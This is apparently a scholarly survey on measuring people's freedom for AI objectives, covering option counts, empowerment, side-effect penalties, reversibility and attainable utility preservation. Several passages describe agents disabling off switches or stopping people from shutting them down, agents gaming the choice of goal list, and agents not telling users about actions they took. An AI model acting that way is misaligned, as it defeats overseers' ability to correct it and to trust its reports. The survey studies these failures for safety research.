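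Weighting options by value also makes it harder to compare one person's options with another's. Carter warned in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom* that value-laden measures lead to "grave problems of interpersonal comparability". If Ana's values set the weights for her options and Ben's values set the weights for his, the two scores have no common unit. Using the same weights for both would give the scores a common unit, but it would favour whichever of them agrees with those weights.

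Carter argued for a value-free measure on the grounds that freedom has value beyond the particular things it allows people to do. Garnett gave several reasons for this view: officials can be mistaken about what is worthwhile, people discover better ways to live by trying things that others dismiss, and acting on one's own judgement is part of a good life. A designer who knows nothing about Ben's plans has a similar reason to count his options without judging their worth.

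The economist Robert Sugden replied in 2003 that every way of counting options reflects a point of view. Carter measured change by the movement of physical objects, but a biologist or an artist would divide the world differently. Sugden argued that any list of options has to rest on assumptions about what people might normally want to do, which he thought unfair to people with original ideas. Carter answered that liberal values could guide the choice of a measure without the measure ranking one way of life above another. Garnett largely agreed with Carter, and thought the remaining dispute was about which measure is best.

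Carter's answer shows that the rule is neutral, but not that its effects are. Measuring physical change does not imply that gardening is better than prayer. But a gardener with a spade can move a lot of earth, while someone who prays moves almost nothing, so an assistant that maximised physical freedom would spend most of its time helping gardeners.

### Measuring variety

If near-duplicates distort a count of options, a designer could measure the variety of the options instead. Garnett imagined a state that allows only heterosexual marriage but issues the licence in many slightly different fonts, so its citizens have many options with very little variety among them.

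Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe developed a general way of measuring range in *A Theory of Diversity* (2002). They assigned a weight λ to each attribute that an option might have. The diversity of a set S is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its options has:

v(S) = sum of λ(A) over every attribute A found in S

Suppose being a car and being a train each have a weight of 1, and the colours red and blue each have a weight of 0.1. A red car and a blue car together score 1.2, and a blue car and a train score 2.1. Adding a red car to the second set raises its score only to 2.2. Counting options is a special case in which each option has one attribute that no other option shares, and all the weights are equal.

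Other measures start from how similar each pair of options is. Martin van Hees described several difficulties with that approach in 2004, and simple formulas can give implausible results. Suppose the distance between a car and a train is 10, and the distance between a red car and a blue car is 1. Adding a red car to a set containing a blue car and a train raises the total distance from 10 to 21, so a near-duplicate appears to double the person's freedom. The average distance falls from 10 to 7, which would imply that the extra option made the person less free.

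All these measures depend on a judgement about which differences matter. Lawrence Crocker remarked that someone who can become a baseball pitcher or a poet is freer than someone who can become a pitcher or a shortstop. Garnett noted that this depends on sorting jobs by what they involve. If we sorted them by first letter instead, "pitcher" and "poet" would be the same kind and "shortstop" would be a different kind.

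Nobody sorts jobs that way, and people who disagree about what is valuable often agree about what is similar. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate can agree that contraception and abortion differ more than two packets of contraceptives do. A measure of variety can therefore be less partisan than a measure of value, but it still disadvantages people with unusual interests, such as collectors, who may care most about differences that everyone else overlooks. Garnett recommended combining quantity, variety and value, and giving quantity more weight the more one cares about neutrality, but gave no formula.

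### Preferences a person might come to have

The economist David Kreps proposed a different account of why options matter in 1979. Foster illustrated the idea with Jill, a graduate who is undecided between teaching and civil engineering. If Jill were certain to choose teaching, the option of engineering would add nothing to the value of her choice. It is valuable because she may turn out to prefer it. A common way of writing the value of a menu A in this model is

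V(A) = sum over s of p(s) × [ highest u(x, s) for any x in A ]

Each s is a preference that Jill might have when the time comes to choose, p(s) is its probability, and u(x, s) is how good option x would then be for her. Suppose she has a 60 percent chance of preferring teaching and a 40 percent chance of preferring engineering, and her preferred career is worth 1 and the other 0. A menu with only teaching is worth 0.6, and a menu with both careers is worth 1. A menu with two teaching jobs is still worth 0.6 if she would always be indifferent between them, so the model handles near-duplicates without a separate measure of similarity.

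Kreps proved that a person's ranking of menus can take this form if adding options never makes a menu worse, and if options that add nothing to a menu still add nothing after the menu has grown. The list of future preferences is partly a way of describing the ranking, since different lists can fit the same ranking.

This approach brings back preferences, which ranking option sets was meant to avoid. A defender can answer that these are only possible preferences, and that no one has to find out which of them the person has. That makes the approach compatible with a goal-agnostic objective. But someone still has to list the possible preferences and choose their probabilities. Two people with the same menu can get different scores if the designer gives them different lists, and a single list for everyone gives no credit for wants that are not on it.

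Counting options is an instance of this approach. Foster noted that when every possible ordering of the options is equally likely, Kenneth Arrow's version of the calculation can reduce to Pattanaik and Xu's count. In the simplest case, there are N options in total, each is equally likely to be a person's favourite, and only the favourite has any value. A menu of k options then contains the favourite with probability k/N, so ranking menus by expected value is the same as ranking them by size.

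A designer who counts options acts as if each item on the list were equally likely to be what someone wants. The designer's assumptions about people then depend on how the list divides up the options. If the list contains "car" and "train", the assumed chance that a traveller wants to drive is one half. Splitting "car" into "red car" and "blue car" raises that chance to two thirds.

### A board of useless switches

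Empowerment has the same fault as counting, and the fault can lead an assistant to shut a person out of everything they want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved this with a small artificial world in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. In one version, a person stands in a hub connected to four rooms, and their goal is to be in one of the rooms. There is also a board with seven switches, which have no bearing on any of the four possible goals. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait.

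A robot can either open the rooms and freeze the switches, or free the switches and block the rooms. If the switches work, the person has eight distinguishable moves at each step, because they can flip one of the seven switches or leave the board alone. Three steps allow 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, which is 9 bits of empowerment. If the rooms are open, the person can enter one of the four rooms at one of the three steps, or never enter one. That makes 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore blocks all four rooms.

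Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used a version of empowerment that covers the whole course of events. Looking only at the final state, as Klyubin and colleagues originally did, gives smaller numbers but the same choice. In three steps the person can leave the board in 64 different patterns (6 bits), but with the rooms open they can end up in only five places (about 2.32 bits).

| What the robot allows | Empowerment over the whole history | Empowerment over the final state | Goals the person can achieve |
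|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping switches | 9 bits | 6 bits | 0 of 4 |
| Entering rooms | 3.70 bits | 2.32 bits | 4 of 4 |

The difference grows without limit as the designer adds switches or steps. Most real environments contain many things like the board. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observed that people care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle is.

They also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, where every outcome was a possible goal. For each state they calculated empowerment and "goal revelation", which is how much an observer could learn from events about which goal the person was pursuing. The two measures picked the same best state in 57.8 percent of the environments. Where they differed, the disagreement was usually small, since the state with the highest goal revelation was on average at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment. Empowerment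 is thus a fair guide when a person might want any of the distinguishable outcomes, but it can do badly when some of them are irrelevant, as in the board example.

A person may also be able to produce different outcomes without being able to produce the one they intend. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues described an interface with two possible goals that gives a person the one they are pursuing 90 percent of the time, and a rewired version that delivers the other goal instead. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits for both, although the person using the rewired interface never gets the goal they are pursuing. Empowerment has the same weakness, because swapping the labels on a keyboard does not change how much information the keystrokes carry about what appears on the screen.

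A designer could remove the board from the description of the world, or score the person on goals instead of states, as Heitzig and Potham do, so that the useless board adds nothing to the score. Both remedies work here because the designer already knows that the switches don't matter. If the list of goals included every pattern on the board, the person could reach 63 new patterns by flipping switches and only four rooms by walking, and a simple count of achievable goals would again give the board more weight than the rooms. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledged that different lists of goals give different scores, and warned that an AI system rewarded for people's ability to achieve goals could game the choice of list.

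### Recounting the rooms

How states are described can also change which person an assistant helps. In the shared house, suppose ten of Ana's 16 rooms under plan 1 are bedrooms, four are bathrooms, one is a kitchen and one is a study. Someone might reasonably say that she has four options, because one bedroom is much like another. Suppose also that her nine rooms under plan 2 are of three kinds, and that no other share, Ana's or Ben's, has two rooms of the same kind. Counting kinds of room instead of rooms changes all three plans.

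| | Kinds of room for Ana | Kinds of room for Ben | Total | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2.00 |
| Plan 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2.58 |
| Plan 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.17 |

When each kind of room counts as one option, plan 3 has the highest total, both as a plain count and in bits. When each room counts separately, it comes last on both, although the house is the same. Counting by kind also removes one of the conflicts between Ana and Ben. Ana loses six rooms in the move from plan 2 to plan 3, but she loses no kinds of room, and Ben gains one kind.

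Both ways of counting are valid. Ten bedrooms are ten options for someone who takes in lodgers and one option for someone who only wants to sleep. The right count for Ana depends on what she might do with the rooms, and a goal-agnostic assistant has no information about that.

The designer can favour Ben just as easily. If his one room under plan 1 is a workshop with 32 tools, and the description of the state records which tool he is holding, he has 32 options, or 5 bits, which is more than Ana has with 16 rooms. If the description records only where people are, he has one option, or 0 bits. The designer may decide whether to record tools without thinking about Ben. The objective would still treat Ana and Ben equally, since if they swapped places the tools would count as her options.

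People whose activities the description covers in detail will therefore tend to get more help. A household robot is likely to keep an accurate record of positions and objects, because it needs this record to move around. Gardening and cooking change many of the things it records, while reading, talking and praying change few of them. The robot could take away a reader's book with little effect on that person's score.

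Measuring options in bits reduces this problem for people who have many options, but not for people who have few. If the designer splits each of Ana's 16 rooms in two, she gains one bit. Ben also gains one bit if the designer splits his only room in two, so one extra distinction in the description can change the total as much as sixteen elsewhere.

Some comparisons do not depend on how anyone divides up the options. If one plan lets everybody do everything they could do under another plan, and lets somebody do more, splitting or merging options cannot make it the worse plan. But most pairs of plans cannot be ranked this way. Foster contrasted the "severe incompleteness" of this test with the "profound arbitrariness" of counting. The test cannot rank any of the three plans in the house example against each other. It would be much more useful to an assistant that could often give one person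 more options without taking any from anyone else.

### Whether one person's freedom costs another's

The political philosopher Hillel Steiner argued that this can never happen because the total amount of freedom in a society is constant, so one person can gain freedom only if someone else loses it. He broke actions down into the places and objects they use at particular times. If Ana controls a chair at noon, nobody else can sit in it at noon. When every place and object is always under somebody's control, new laws or arrangements can move freedom from one person to another but cannot create more of it.

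The argument depends on Steiner's strict definition of freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people are unfree to do something only if others make it physically impossible, and that every person is either free or unfree to do any given thing. So someone whose path is blocked by a fallen tree is still free to walk along it. Removing the tree gives nobody more freedom in this sense, but it gives everyone who uses the path more options. Even if Steiner is right, then, assistants that increase what people are able to do can help one person without harming another.

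Carter denied that the total is constant, even for freedom from interference by others. For him, a person's freedom depends on which combinations of actions other people would prevent, and on how likely they are to do so. Measured this way, everyone's freedom can increase at once. If two neighbours who keep blocking each other's driveways both stop, each can do more than before. Steiner could answer that only one car can occupy a given spot at a given moment. So the disagreement is partly about whether to count options like using a driveway, which two people can both have, or options like filling a particular space at a particular time, which only one of them can have.

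Another difficulty is that an option can be open to each person in a group without being open to all of them at once. G. A. Cohen argued that each worker in a capitalist economy might be free to escape the working class by starting a business, but only because most of the others do not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Adding up the workers' individual freedoms would count an escape for every worker, even though they could not all escape. Similarly, an assistant might count the last free meeting room as an option for each member of a team.

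Nicolas Gravel, Jean-François Laslier and Alain Trannoy addressed this problem in a 1998 paper on individual freedom of choice in a social setting. Basteck and Lojkine studied it for procedures in which people report their preferences and nobody can gain by lying. They defined a person's freedom as the set of outcomes she could obtain for herself by changing her report while everyone else's stayed the same. If three people each take one of three objects in turn, the first has three options, the second two and the third one.

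Basteck and Lojkine proved that one person can sometimes gain freedom without anyone else losing any. For example, one committee might always impose plan a, while another adopts plan b whenever every member likes b at least as much. Each member has at least as much freedom under the second procedure, and has more whenever all the others accept b. A procedure is efficient if no other truthful procedure would benefit some people without harming others. Once a procedure is efficient, nobody can gain freedom without someone else losing some, as long as each outcome could be anyone's favourite.

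Efficiency does not require dividing freedom equally. A dictatorship is also efficient, because nobody else can gain freedom unless the dictator loses some. In the turn-taking example, the first person's three choices leave the other two with three different pairs of objects, so her freedom to choose for herself is also power over what they get. Basteck and Lojkine proved that the number of outcomes a person can choose for herself always equals the number she can impose on others when any change to her own outcome also changes someone else's, and vice versa. They also found a conflict in procedures that assign one object to each of four or more people. If such a procedure is efficient and no group can gain by lying, it can either give everyone a completely free choice in at least some circumstances or keep each person's power over any other to a minimum, but not both.

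## Keeping the world reversible

Measures of freedom and empowerment score how many options someone has. A more cautious kind of objective gives an AI system an ordinary task, such as crossing a room, and penalises it only for removing options that would otherwise exist. The designer no longer has to decide how many options people should have, but does have to decide which options would otherwise exist, and that decision can favour some people over others.

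A robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly will knock over a vase in its path unless its designer specified that it should avoid vases, and no designer can list everything a robot should leave alone. Researchers call this the side effects problem.

### Measuring what an action closes off

The simplest penalty depends on whether the system could still return to its starting state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) points out that this fails when the task itself is irreversible, such as making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Once return is impossible, the penalty is already at its maximum and stays the same whether the system breaks one vase or a hundred, so it gives the system no reason to avoid further damage.

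They proposed looking at every state, not just the starting one. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

Here N is the number of steps the system takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the system is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. When γ is 1, R is the probability of ever reaching y, however many steps it takes.

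The relative reachability penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state b:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × sum over all states x of max[ R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 ]

|S| is the number of states, so d is the average loss of reachability. The maximum means that states which have become easier to reach earn no credit and can't make up for losses elsewhere. At each step the system receives its task reward minus β × d, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

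Suppose a robot is on the left of a room with a vase in the middle. There are four states, because the robot can be on the left or the right and the vase can be whole or broken. Walking through the vase takes one step and walking around it takes two. If the baseline is the state where the robot is still on the left and the vase is whole, the robot can reach all four states from it.

| Where the robot ends up | States it can still reach | Penalty with γ = 1 | Penalty with γ = 0.9 |
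|---|---|---|---|
| On the right, vase whole | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0.07 |
| On the right, vase broken | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

With γ = 0.9, even the harmless trip incurs a small penalty, because the robot is now further from where it began. If the shortcut earns one extra unit of reward, γ is 1 and β is 3, the penalty for breaking the vase is 1.5 units, so the robot walks around it. A cook with the same penalty would still break eggs to make an omelette that earns 50 units.

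Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in a grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. Pushing the box down is quicker but leaves it stuck in a corner, while pushing it to the right leaves it movable. Neither lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The agent pushed the box into the corner when given the simple penalty for being unable to restore that state, but took the longer route when given relative reachability.

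### What the world is compared with

The penalty also depends on the baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues compared three. The most obvious is the starting state. They tested it in a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry diner. Once the diner eats the dish, every state that contains it becomes unreachable, and the agent receives the penalty. To avoid this, the agent took the dish off the belt, even though this didn't help it reach its own goal any faster. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

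A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The diner would have eaten anyway, so the agent leaves the dish alone. But in another grid, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. With this baseline, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, and so a safe vase counted as a deviation.

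The third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, the baseline includes the safe vase, so the agent has no reason to put it back. To catch delayed effects, the program also simulates what would follow from each state if the agent then did nothing. The table shows whether the agent behaved well under relative reachability with a discount.

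| Test | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Inaction for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the diner's food alone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves the rescued vase off the belt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeps the box out of the corner | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These results favoured the stepwise baseline, and researchers still use it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopted it because it penalises each action only once and does not penalise inaction.

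By 2020, however, its proponents had found a problem. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, described an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. One step later the open door is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to go back and close it. If the baseline were inaction since the start, the agent would have a reason to close the door. An agent should therefore undo its own actions in some cases but not in others, and neither inaction baseline distinguishes between them. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using inaction since the start and rewarding the agent for as long as the vase stays whole. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges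 for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, objected that such a continuing reward would give the agent a reason to stop people from switching it off.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a system driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, which is far worse than spilling the passenger's coffee.

### Preparing for an unknown next task

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues also argued that side effects matter because someone may later want the system to do something else in the same place. They rewarded the agent for how well it could do an unknown future task, with every state equally likely to be the goal. A task whose goal is n steps away is worth γⁿ. With this reward alone, the agent would interfere again, since some future tasks need the sushi.

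They therefore added an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. Both agents set out for the future goal, and the real one earns its reward only when both have arrived. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs m, the task is worth γ to the power of the larger of n and m. The real agent gains nothing by being quicker than the reference agent and loses by being slower. Tasks that need an already eaten dish are worth nothing to it. When each action has only one possible result, this method gives the same incentives as relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in this case, an agent with no other task does best by doing nothing.

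The proof does not cover chance events. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should leave the visitor alone that time and avoid breaking the vase itself the other nine. To do this, it needs to know whether the visitor will knock over the vase this time, which it cannot learn outside a simulation.

In the experiments, an exact version of the method avoided interference and side effects in all four grids where it could run. On the hardest grid, with three boxes, it ran out of memory. A neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for an agent with no penalty. In the sushi grid, the approximation interfered with the dish 0.05 times per episode when it used the reference agent and 0.64 times when it didn't.

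### Whose ability to return

In all these experiments, reachability means what the AI agent can reach. Other people enter the calculation only as part of how the world responds to the agent. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that relative reachability compares the options the agent has when it acts with those it would have if it did nothing.

Suppose a robot locks Ben in his room and keeps the key. Every state with Ben outside is still reachable, because the robot could unlock the door and Ben would walk out. With no discount, the penalty is therefore zero, even though Ben can't open the door himself. With γ = 0.99 and one step needed to unlock the door, it is at most 0.01. By the same reasoning, the robot could hold back the diner's dish all evening without penalty as long as it could still deliver it. In Yang and colleagues' hallway, the assistant that shut a bystander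 in behind a box could have pulled the box out again, so its action would also count as reversible.

The robot can also make the opposite error and count a reversible loss as permanent. If it drops a cable behind a cupboard that Ana can move but the robot cannot, it may count the cable as permanently lost unless its model predicts that she will retrieve it.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, made this criticism of the earlier work. In their example, an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it around for its whole shift, long after it has finished with it. The agent loses no options, but its co-workers can't do their jobs. They proposed adding a term for how well others could do afterwards. The version meant to prevent harm is

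sum over V of P(V) × min[ V(s), V(s₀) ]

Each V is a value function, a rule that gives the total reward someone could expect from each state. P(V) is the probability of V, s is the state the agent leaves behind, and s₀ is the starting state. The agent loses reward if others end up worse off than they started, but earns nothing extra if they end up better off.

The list of value functions can represent several people or several guesses about what one person wants, and the formula is the same in both cases. With two equally weighted functions, the agent's penalty is the same for certainly harming one of two people as for an even chance of harming the only person present. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also gave versions that represent each person separately, including one that depends only on whoever is worst off. All these formulas need a list of goals people might have, so addressing whose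 options count requires part of the work that a goal-agnostic objective was meant to avoid.

### Undoing what software agents do

People now ask the same question about software agents that edit files, send messages and change databases. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, argued that an agent can adapt to a user's change of mind only as far as its earlier actions allow. They sorted actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that a further action can make up for, and those that nothing can repair. Sending an email is an action that can be made up for, because the agent can send a correction. By their definition, the correction is good enough if the outcome is acceptable under the user's new instructions, even if it doesn't satisfy the person who received the email. *POLAR* (2026) is stricter, because it scores tool calls by how far later actions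 could undo them and gives no credit for undoing a call with external side effects.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An agent may meet the first condition but not the other two.

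Their experiments also showed that returning to the starting state can itself harm people. In eight trials, an agent edited a file, someone else then edited it too, and the researchers tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work every time. A more careful merge removed only the agent's edit in the four trials where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, both edits were on the same line, and the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a penalty measured from the starting state would be zero despite the lost row.

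An action that an agent could undo may also stay in place because nobody knows about it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on tasks where a tool returned incomplete results. When the researchers replaced an irreversible action with a reversible one, four of 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often in one condition. In another condition, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted, so users often had no reason to ask for a reversal.

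Learning agents can benefit greatly from undoing mistakes in settings that allow it. In two test environments, *Learning to Undo* (2025) combined an estimate of reversibility with a way to roll back bad moves, and reported over 99 percent fewer catastrophic failures. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) found that such methods got stuck as the environment became less reversible, while agents that were reset from outside after each episode kept learning. In a shared house or office, an outside reset means someone has to clean up.

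### Equal weights for unequal losses

The relative reachability penalty gives every state the same weight, which seems neutral among goals. But each state combines facts about many objects, and this affects how well the penalty protects each object.

Suppose a room contains several vases, each of which can be whole or broken. With no discount, breaking the first makes half of all states unreachable, a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second removes half of the remaining states and adds 0.25, and breaking the third adds 0.125. If the first vase is Ana's and the second is Ben's, Ben's gets half the protection only because it is second to break. The robot would also take less care in a house where much is already broken. If ten other things were broken before it arrived, and the designer's list of states includes those in which they are whole, breaking an eleventh adds only about 0.0005 to the penalty,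 so people who have already lost a lot would get the least protection against losing more.

The level of detail in the robot's map also matters here, as it does with counts of options. If the map records Ana's chair as either broken or standing in one of nine places, breaking the chair removes nine tenths of the reachable states. If it records Ben's lamp, which is fixed to the wall, as either working or broken, breaking the lamp removes half.

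Krakovna and colleagues accepted that people care more about reaching some states than others. They suggested reducing these distortions by giving each state a weight learned from human feedback. The designer would then have to find out what people value and decide whose feedback to use. Krakovna doubted in the interview that a penalty could be useful without any information about what people value.

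### Protecting whoever is already well placed

Measuring each person's own options would stop the robot from treating Ben's locked door as open, but we would still have to decide what to compare those options with. Suppose the assistant in the shared house is never allowed to reduce the number of rooms that Ana or Ben can reach. The table shows what this rule implies for each possible current arrangement.

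| Present arrangement | Switch to plan 1 | Switch to plan 2 | Switch to plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 (Ana 16, Ben 1) | no change | Ana loses 7 | Ana loses 13 |
| Plan 2 (Ana 9, Ben 2) | Ben loses 1 | no change | Ana loses 6 |
| Plan 3 (Ana 3, Ben 3) | Ben loses 2 | Ben loses 1 | no change |

Every switch between plans takes rooms from someone, so the assistant keeps whichever plan is already in place. The rule treats Ana and Ben equally, but if the house starts with plan 1, Ben stays in one room for as long as the rule lasts.

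Turning the rule into a penalty makes change possible but favours one direction. If the assistant is penalised one point for each room a person loses, moving from plan 1 to plan 3 incurs 13 points and moving back incurs 2. The assistant therefore needs a much larger benefit to its task to justify making the house equal than to justify making it unequal. People with many options have more to lose, so a penalty on losses protects them more. Measuring losses in bits brings the two penalties closer, to 2.42 and 1.58, but doesn't make them equal.

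The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar criticism of American constitutional law. In *The Partial Constitution* (1993), he argued that the Supreme Court treated the existing distribution of wealth and opportunity as neutral, so that leaving it alone looked impartial and changing it looked partisan. He called this "status quo neutrality" and objected that the existing distribution is itself partly a product of law, since centuries of property and contract rules helped determine who owns what. Sunstein traced the mistake to the early twentieth century, when the Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours in *Lochner v. New York*. *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* examines whether the judges of that period really took government inaction as their baseline, but the argument about baselines does not depend on the answer.

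The same point applies to an assistant that compares its effects with doing nothing, because what happens when it does nothing depends on earlier decisions by other people. If the doors in the house lock themselves at night unless the assistant intervenes, Ben is locked in by default, and the assistant is not penalized for leaving him there. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that a default can have bad outcomes but that the agent does not cause them. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it lets whoever installed the locks decide what counts as harmless.

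There are still good reasons to use a baseline. People make plans around what they have. Ana may have promised a room to a lodger, and taking it away would upset her plans in a way that failing to give Ben another room would not upset his. A system that leaves existing arrangements alone is also easier to predict.

A machine that doesn't know what people want has another reason for caution. Lindner and colleagues explained that penalties on change assume people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. If so, a large change made without knowing their wishes will more often do harm than good. This is plausible for a kitchen, but an arrangement reflects the wishes of those who had the power to make it, so it is better evidence of what Ana wants than of what Ben wants.

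A system that departs from the status quo also needs some other standard for who should have what, and somebody has to choose it. Sunstein's critics objected that he would displace democratic decisions. People could object more strongly to a household robot that redistributed rooms by its own theory of fairness.

These reasons support a baseline best when the system is one of many influences and people can still change the arrangement themselves. They are much weaker when the assistant controls the doors and Ana and Ben can't move anything without its help. A rule against taking rooms from anyone then makes the present arrangement permanent, and Ana's expectations are secure only because Ben can't change it.

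### The value of waiting

Environmental economists have worked out how much caution under ignorance is worth. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work, studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. Developing it is irreversible, but a society that waits may learn how valuable the wilderness is and can still develop it later. The extra value of waiting is called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision, and says it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

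Suppose a dam would flood a valley and bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. Leaving the valley alone is worth 8 in the first period and either 2 or 16 in the second, with equal probability, so 9 on average. A planner who waits and can't find out which it will be builds in the second period, because 10 is more than 9. A planner who waits and finds out in time builds if the valley is worth 2 and keeps it if it is worth 16, so the second period is worth 13 on average.

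| Decision | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Wait, without learning | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Wait and learn | 8 | 13 | 21 |

The quasi-option value is 3, which is how much more waiting is worth with learning than without it. That is enough to change the decision here, since a planner who ignored the chance to learn would build at once.

A reachability penalty is much cruder than Arrow and Fisher's method because it ignores benefits, probabilities and the prospect of learning. It would count against the dam even if nobody could ever learn anything new about the valley. Their method justifies keeping an option open only when someone might come to want it enough.

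But the method needs one figure for the dam's value and another for the valley's, and each figure is already a sum of benefits to different people. Suppose Ben, who runs a mill, gets everything the dam produces, and Ana, who fishes in the valley, gets everything the valley provides.

| Decision | Ana's expected benefit | Ben's expected benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 20 | 20 |
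| Wait and learn | 16 | 5 | 21 |

Waiting keeps the planner's options open, but Ben loses 15 and Ana gains 16. Part of Ben's loss is also irreversible, because he never gets back the 10 he would have earned in the first period. Waiting therefore scores higher only if a unit of benefit to Ana counts for more than 15/16 as much as a unit to Ben. If the planner gave Ben's benefits 10 percent more weight, building now would score 22 and waiting 21.5, so the planner would flood the valley.

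## Preserving the ability to pursue many goals

A reachability penalty protects states of the world, but people mostly value a state for what someone can do in it. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead penalises an AI system for changing how well it could pursue a range of goals. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes AUP for cases where a designer specifies the wrong reward function and corrects it later. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken the equipment, but a robot that can still pursue many goals can probably pursue the right one.

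### The penalty

The designer supplies a list of n auxiliary goals, each written as a reward function. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the system would earn if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued goal i as well as it could. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the system's reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × sum over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

R is the reward for the task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The vertical bars mean that becoming better at a goal counts as much as becoming worse at it by the same amount. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses this form of the formula. The 2019 version divided the summed change by the total the system could achieve after doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary goals would not matter.

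Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. Walking through the vase earns a task reward of 1, and walking around it earns 0.9 because it takes longer. The designer has listed three auxiliary goals, and λ is 0.1.

| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After walking through the vase | After walking around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Stacking boxes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
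| Taking in parcels at the far door | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Average size of change | | 2 | 0.67 |
| Task reward minus penalty | | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The robot walks around the vase, although nobody told it that vases matter. It also receives a small penalty for moving closer to the far door, because moving there makes it better able to take in parcels.

Turner and his co-authors penalised gains in a system's ability to pursue goals, as well as losses, to discourage it from disabling its off switch. If a system expects people to shut it down, doing nothing leaves it unable to pursue any goal, and disabling the switch makes it better able to pursue nearly all of them. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from disabling the switch. But penalising gains also discourages some kinds of help. If the robot unlocks Ben's door and can then enter his room itself, it is penalised for that gain as much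 as it would be for an equal loss.

### Results in small worlds

The first experiments used five small grids. In each, an agent could do its task with or without causing one side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person who is pacing, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt that will destroy it, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The agent normally had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1.

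| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| AUP, planning with a model of the grid | None |
| AUP, learning by trial and error | Off switch |
| AUP, penalising losses only | Off switch |
| AUP, measuring from the starting state | Off switch, pallet |
| AUP, measuring from inaction since the start | Rescued vase |
| Relative reachability | Off switch, rescued vase |
| No penalty | Crate, pacing person, off switch |

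The trial-and-error agent failed because it looked only one step ahead. It had two steps to disable the switch, so if it did nothing on the first, it could still act on the second. Turner and colleagues calculated that the penalty for disabling the switch immediately was therefore 1, whereas it would have been 250 if the agent had compared that action with being shut down. The planning agent that passed every test avoided this problem by comparing what would happen if it did nothing for several more steps after each choice.

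Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the same baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. So these results support those two choices more than they support using goals instead of states. On the crate test, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. If the ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to the ability to pursue another, a designer would have needed a huge number of random goals to find one that protected the crate.

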